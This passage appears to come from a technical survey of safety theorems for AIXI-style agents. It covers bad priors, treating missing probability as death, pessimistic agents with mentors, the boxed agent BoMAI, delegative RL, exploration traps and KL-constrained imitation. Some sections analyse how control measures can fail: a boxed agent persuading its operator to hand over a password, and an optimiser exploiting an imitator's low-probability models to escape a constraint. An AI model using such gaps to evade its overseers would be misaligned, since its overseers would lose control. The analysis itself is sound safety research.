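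The construction works for Bayesian agents in general if someone can choose the weights freely, so the danger extends to computable mixtures. The developer of a small mixture can at least check the list of environments for any that punish every departure from one policy. Leike describes another bad prior that stops even the computable agent AIXItl from taking any action.

### Missing probability as a chance of death

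*Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Martin, Everitt and Hutter, 2016) interprets the probability missing from some of AIXI's environments as the chance that the agent dies, after which it receives no percepts and takes no actions. The paper proves that dying has the same value as entering a state that gives a reward of 0 forever.

Whether 0 is a good or bad reward depends on the range of possible rewards. Martin and colleagues consider an agent that knows its environment and has at least one option whose value isn't 0. This agent avoids certain death if rewards are never negative, but seeks it if they are always negative. In an environment with no missing probability, subtracting 1 from every reward would not change any of the agent's choices.

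Suppose an agent has one step left. A risky action gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.5 and otherwise produces no percept. A safe action gives 0.6 for certain.

| Implementation | Value of the risky action | Value of the safe action | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| rewards from 0 to 1 | 0.5 | 0.6 | safe |
| the same rewards, lowered by 1 | 0 | −0.4 | risky |
| rewards from 0 to 1, probabilities rescaled to sum to 1 | 1 | 0.6 | risky |

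Each row is a different specification, and a program could refine any of them exactly. The lower two reverse the agent's choice, although an engineer might regard them as tidier versions of the first. Martin and colleagues tentatively suggest using negative rewards as a tripwire, so that an agent capable enough to destroy itself would do so. Rescaling the probabilities would disable that tripwire without changing the rewards.

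Existing code often lacks this trait. The probabilities in MC-AIXI-CTW's context-tree mixture always sum to 1, so it has no built-in chance of death. A direct approximation of ξ, by contrast, is missing some probability only because the program has not finished its computation. The program counts that missing probability as zero reward, which is the worst outcome when rewards run from 0 to 1 and the best when they run from −1 to 0. In the second case, it favours actions whose consequences it has not had time to work out.

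*Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) questions the interpretation, finding no strong argument that missing probability tends to match a real chance of death. Its alternative treats the missing probability as a defect of the predictor, represented by a credal set of all the ways to distribute it. An agent that maximises the lower expectation over this set assigns the missing part the worst available reward, so lowering all rewards by 1 lowers every value by 1 and changes no choice. The paper also finds that this alternative can have better computability properties.

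AIXI becomes less cautious the longer it survives. Suppose the true environment kills the agent with probability 0.1 at each step, and AIXI's class also contains a second environment that gives the same percepts but never kills the agent. Each step the agent survives multiplies the true environment's weight relative to the safe one by 0.9, so after 50 steps this ratio is about 0.5% of its initial value. Martin and colleagues prove that AIXI's estimate of its immediate risk tends to 0 along the history it experiences, though it may still believe that an untried action, such as jumping off a cliff, would kill it. This is ordinary Bayesian updating, so the same thing happens in any computable mixture that contains both environments.

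### A pessimistic agent that respects precedent

*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) defines an agent that avoids new kinds of accident without a list of them. The agent has a countable class of weighted world models and a mentor who can choose an action on request. At each step, it ranks the models by current weight and keeps the fewest top-ranked models whose combined weight exceeds a fraction β of the total. It plans for the worst case among these models. It asks the mentor if every plan has a worst-case value of 0, and sometimes when a randomly drawn pair of models suggests that the mentor could do much better.

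Let E be an event, such as opening the valve, that a program can detect from the history and latest action. Let μ be the true environment, and let μ_E be a model that matches μ until E happens and gives a reward of 0 forever afterwards. If w(μ_E) is the initial weight of μ_E, then with probability at least

1 − (1 − β)/w(μ_E),

the agent never causes E for the first time. The mentor may still cause it. For w(μ_E) = 0.001 and β = 0.99999, the chance that the agent causes it is at most 1%, over an unlimited lifetime.

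The proof has four steps:

1. The class contains μ_E as well as μ.
2. Until E happens, μ and μ_E make the same predictions, so the ratio of their weights stays constant.
3. The weight of the true environment rarely collapses. The chance that it ever falls to 1/k of its initial value is at most 1/k.
4. While μ_E has a weight above 1 − β, it must be among the models the agent keeps. Causing E then has a worst-case value of 0, so the agent either finds an action with a positive value or asks the mentor.

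None of these steps requires a universal class. Cohen and Hutter note that the theorem holds for any class with the closure property in step 1, and they obtain that property by including every model within certain limits on time and memory. A developer could start with 1,000 simulators and 1,000 hazard detectors, then add a version of each simulator for each detector, giving about a million models. If they are weighted equally, w(μ_E) is about one in a million, and limiting the risk to 1% requires β = 1 − 10^(−8). The agent then starts by considering every model. This version covers only the listed hazards, whereas the original covers every event that a fast enough program can detect, including events nobody has thought of.

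That breadth is limited because Cohen and Hutter choose β after fixing E. For β = 0.99999, the bound does not cover a hazard whose w(μ_E) is below 0.00001, and fewer than 100,000 models can have more weight than that. The theorem also applies equally to harmful and useful novelties, so the agent may avoid the first use of a good medicine just as it avoids the first explosion.

An exact version of the agent would have to plan over an infinite future, and over infinitely many models if the class is infinite. Cohen and Hutter give an algorithm for an ε-optimal version. With a discount of 0.99 per step and ε = 0.01, the algorithm plans 459 steps ahead. If there are two actions and two percepts, there are about 10^276 possible futures of that length.

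The safety proof requires much less than this. Under μ_E, every future that begins with E has a total reward of exactly 0, whether a planner looks 459 steps ahead or five, and whether it examines all such futures or a sample. The proof works for any program that keeps a set of models covering more than β of the total weight, and that either takes an action with a positive worst-case value or asks the mentor. This specification is looser than "act as the ideal pessimist acts", and a program can refine it exactly if the list of models is short enough to process. Keeping more models than necessary is safe, as it is with an outer credal set.

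The looser specification does not preserve the agent's performance, since a program could meet it by taking poor actions, as long as their value is positive. Cohen and Hutter prove performance theorems for the exact policy, showing that its value eventually at least matches the mentor's and that its probability of asking for help tends to 0. They give no bound on how long either takes, and they note that traps make regret bounds impossible in general environments.

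### What the mentor may still do

The condition "unless the mentor causes it" is weaker than it looks. In one of Cohen and Hutter's examples, the mentor flips a fair coin to choose between heads, which gives a reward of 1, and tails, which gives 1/2. They prove that for any β, the agent picks heads more than half the time in the long run. An observer comparing a fair coin with a slightly biased one will therefore eventually be 99% sure of the bias, which would have only a small chance of ever happening if the mentor made every choice.

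A program can easily detect when the observer reaches 99%, so the precedent theorem covers this event. With β close to 1, the agent almost certainly doesn't make the choice that takes the observer to 99%. But the event is certain to happen, so the mentor almost certainly makes that choice, in response to a request from the agent. A developer who relies on the theorem therefore has to trust the mentor in situations the agent brings about, not only in those the mentor would reach alone.

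### A boxed agent that gains nothing from power

*Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2019) bases its safety argument on the agent's surroundings. The agent, BoMAI, runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator, who reads its text and enters rewards. The episode ends when the operator opens the door to leave. BoMAI chooses actions only for the reward of the current episode, under the single most probable model. It can't affect the outside world until the door opens, and by then it has received all the episode's rewards, so power outside the room is of no use to it.

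A human mentor takes over some episodes, with a probability proportional to the information BoMAI expects to gain, capped at 1. Cohen and colleagues assume that BoMAI's classes of models include the true environment and the mentor's policy, and that its initial uncertainty has finite entropy. They prove that the squares of these probabilities have a finite expected sum, because there is only a finite amount to learn. They also prove that BoMAI eventually earns at least as much reward as the mentor.

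With a computable class, a developer can calculate a numerical limit from the first of these results. Suppose there are 16 possible environments and 4 possible mentor policies, all 64 pairs have equal prior weight, and the probability of exploring equals the expected information gain in nats. Under BoMAI's prior, the expected sum of the squared exploration probabilities is at most ln 64, or about 4.2. In the true environment, it is at most 64 times that, or about 266. The expected number of episodes with an exploration probability of 0.1 or more is therefore at most about 26,600. If the class contains all computable functions, nobody can calculate such a limit because the prior weight of the true pair is unknown.

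The safety argument requires the model BoMAI acts on, its most probable one, to treat events after the episode as irrelevant to the reward. It does not require universality. Cohen and colleagues prove that BoMAI's predictions become accurate for its own policy and the mentor's, but the predictions may stay wrong about actions that neither policy takes. For their formal safety result, they therefore restrict the models and the weights on them and add a further assumption. They then show that BoMAI is *probably* unambitious in the limit.

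Even an exact refinement of BoMAI would inherit a weaker safety guarantee than the paper's title suggests. BoMAI is indifferent to outside power, so it has no reason to avoid it. Suppose two reports would each earn a reward of 0.9, but one would persuade the operator to hand over a password after leaving the room. The reports tie, so BoMAI may choose either, and a program that always picks the persuasive one refines the specification exactly. The harmful choice has an action gap of 0, so no bound on lost value excludes it. To rule it out, the developer would have to add a tie-breaking rule that favours the harmless report, which requires a way to tell which report is harmless.

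### Asking for help when mistakes are permanent

Neither the pessimistic agent nor BoMAI has a proven limit on its total losses in an environment with traps. Suppose an agent faces two doors, one leading to a reward of 1 per step forever and the other to 0 forever, and it can't tell which is which. Whatever it does, in at least one of the two worlds it picks the wrong door with probability at least 1/2, so its regret there grows by at least 1/2 per step.

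Kosoy's *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (2019) addresses this problem by giving the agent an adviser who can act on its behalf. Kosoy points out that most earlier theorems either assumed that no mistake is fatal or accepted many fatal mistakes during training. The paper derives a regret bound for finitely many environments, each a finite-state Markov decision process. Cohen and Hutter describe the setting as one where the agent has an expert mentor and the true environment is among those it considers.

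Of the theorems considered here, this one needs the least translation, because its hypotheses are already finite and a program can store them all.

A regret bound, like a bound on value, limits how much reward an agent loses but doesn't rule out accidents. Suppose the best policy earns a reward of 1 at every step for 10,000 steps, and an agent's regret is at most 500. An agent that falls into a permanent trap at the first step loses 10,000, so the probability of this is at most 5%. An agent that falls into a trap in the last 100 steps loses at most 100, so the bound allows this to happen every time.

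### Which assumptions a computable class can meet

The proofs for the pessimistic agent and BoMAI both rely on the inequality behind the earlier regret bound for mixtures. This inequality implies that the mixture's weight on the true environment rarely falls close to zero, and that its predictions converge along the history the agent experiences. Both results also hold for a computable mixture if the true environment is on its list.

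| Guarantee | What the class must contain | What must hold outside the program |
|---|---|---|
| the pessimistic agent does not cause E first | μ and μ_E | the mentor will not cause E, even in situations the agent creates |
| the pessimistic agent eventually earns as much as its mentor | μ and the mentor's policy | rewards stay above some positive minimum |
| BoMAI explores less and less | μ and the mentor's policy, with finite entropy | a mentor is available for exploratory episodes |
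| BoMAI gains nothing from outside power | μ, with restrictions on the other models | the room is sealed and rewards end with the episode |
| the delegative agent has bounded regret | finitely many finite-state environments, including the true one | an adviser is available |

No theorem in the table requires a universal class. A universal class makes it easy to accept the assumption that μ belongs to the class, and Cohen and Hutter call that assumption innocuous for the class of all semicomputable models. If the class is a list of 1,000 simulators, justifying the assumption becomes the developer's main burden. The assumption fails if the world contains a copy of the agent, because such a world is too complex to be on the list.

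### Exploration leads to traps

More exploration is a well-known remedy for AIXI's dependence on its prior. Meulemans and colleagues recall an early conjecture that AIXI would converge to optimal behaviour in every computable environment. The conjecture is false because a bad prior can prevent this convergence. The paper mentions Thompson sampling as one way to alleviate the problem.

The strongest guarantee of this kind is strong asymptotic optimality, which means the agent's value converges to the best achievable value in every environment in the class. *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (2019) presents an agent, Inq, that achieves this for all computable environments. Inq plans over a bounded horizon and explores more when it expects to learn more.

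But an agent with this guarantee has to try everything. Suppose it has never pressed a certain button. Some computable environment is consistent with all its observations so far and gives the maximum reward forever once the button has been pressed. To be optimal there, the agent must eventually press the button, and it must do so in the real world too, because it can't tell the two apart. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (2020) proves that a strongly asymptotically optimal agent eventually causes every conceivable event either to happen or to become inaccessible. If the event is the agent's own destruction, the agent either dies or loses the ability to destroy itself. The theorem assumes that the agent can't secure near-maximal rewards forever, because an agent that could do so could stop exploring. According to the paper, its results hold for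 all existing asymptotically optimal agents even without that assumption.

Leike and Hutter doubt that the weaker version of the criterion is worth having. An agent can satisfy it by entering a trap, since every policy is optimal once nothing more can be gained. They also point out that BayesExp, which satisfies it, must sometimes explore even when it knows that exploring is very likely to reduce its reward or be dangerous.

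This argument requires a rich class of environments. If no environment on a computable list rewards pressing the button, an agent can be asymptotically optimal for that list without ever pressing it. The programs in a converging sequence also don't have to explore forever, but code that explores for a limited time can still fall into the same traps. The exploration schedule Veness and colleagues used for Pacman amounts to about 100,000 random actions. If one random action in 10,000 were fatal, the chance of surviving them all would be less than 1 in 20,000.

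### Staying close to an imitator

A developer might try to keep an agent safe by penalising it for departing from a trusted person's behaviour. The usual measure is KL divergence, which takes the logarithm of the ratio of the agent's probability to the trusted person's for each sequence of actions, then averages over what the agent does. If the trusted person never does X, an agent that might do X has infinite KL divergence, so any finite limit on the divergence rules out X.

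In practice, the developer doesn't have the person's policy, only a model trained to imitate it. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2024) warns that this substitution weakens the constraint, because an optimiser can exploit possibilities to which a Bayesian imitator assigns a low but nonzero probability.

This follows from the inequality behind the positive results. Suppose the imitator is a mixture of models of the person, and one model, π′, has a current weight of one in a million. In π′, the person does X whenever a certain alarm sounds. The alarm has never sounded, so no observation has lowered the weight of π′ relative to the correct model. The mixture gives any sequence of actions at least a millionth of the probability that π′ gives it. The KL divergence of π′ from the imitator is therefore at most log₂(1,000,000), or about 20 bits, in total, even over a billion steps. If X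 earns more reward, an agent allowed 20 bits of divergence from the imitator can adopt π′ and do X every time the alarm sounds, even though its divergence from the real person, who would never do X then, is infinite.

The paper recommends a pessimistic imitator instead. At each step, this imitator gives an action the lowest probability that any sufficiently plausible model of the person gives it, and it assigns the remaining probability to asking for help. If the correct model is among the plausible ones, the imitator never gives an action more probability than the person would. A limit on KL divergence from this imitator is then at least as strict as the same limit on divergence from the person. The paper describes the ordinary imitator as enforcing "Don't do anything [that you know] I would never do" and the pessimistic one as enforcing "Don't do anything I might never do".

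The pessimistic imitator is intractable as defined. The paper also acknowledges that the imitator's continuing need for human oversight may be a significant drawback. An approximation can err on the safe side by adding models to the plausible set, but each added model may make the imitator ask for help more often.
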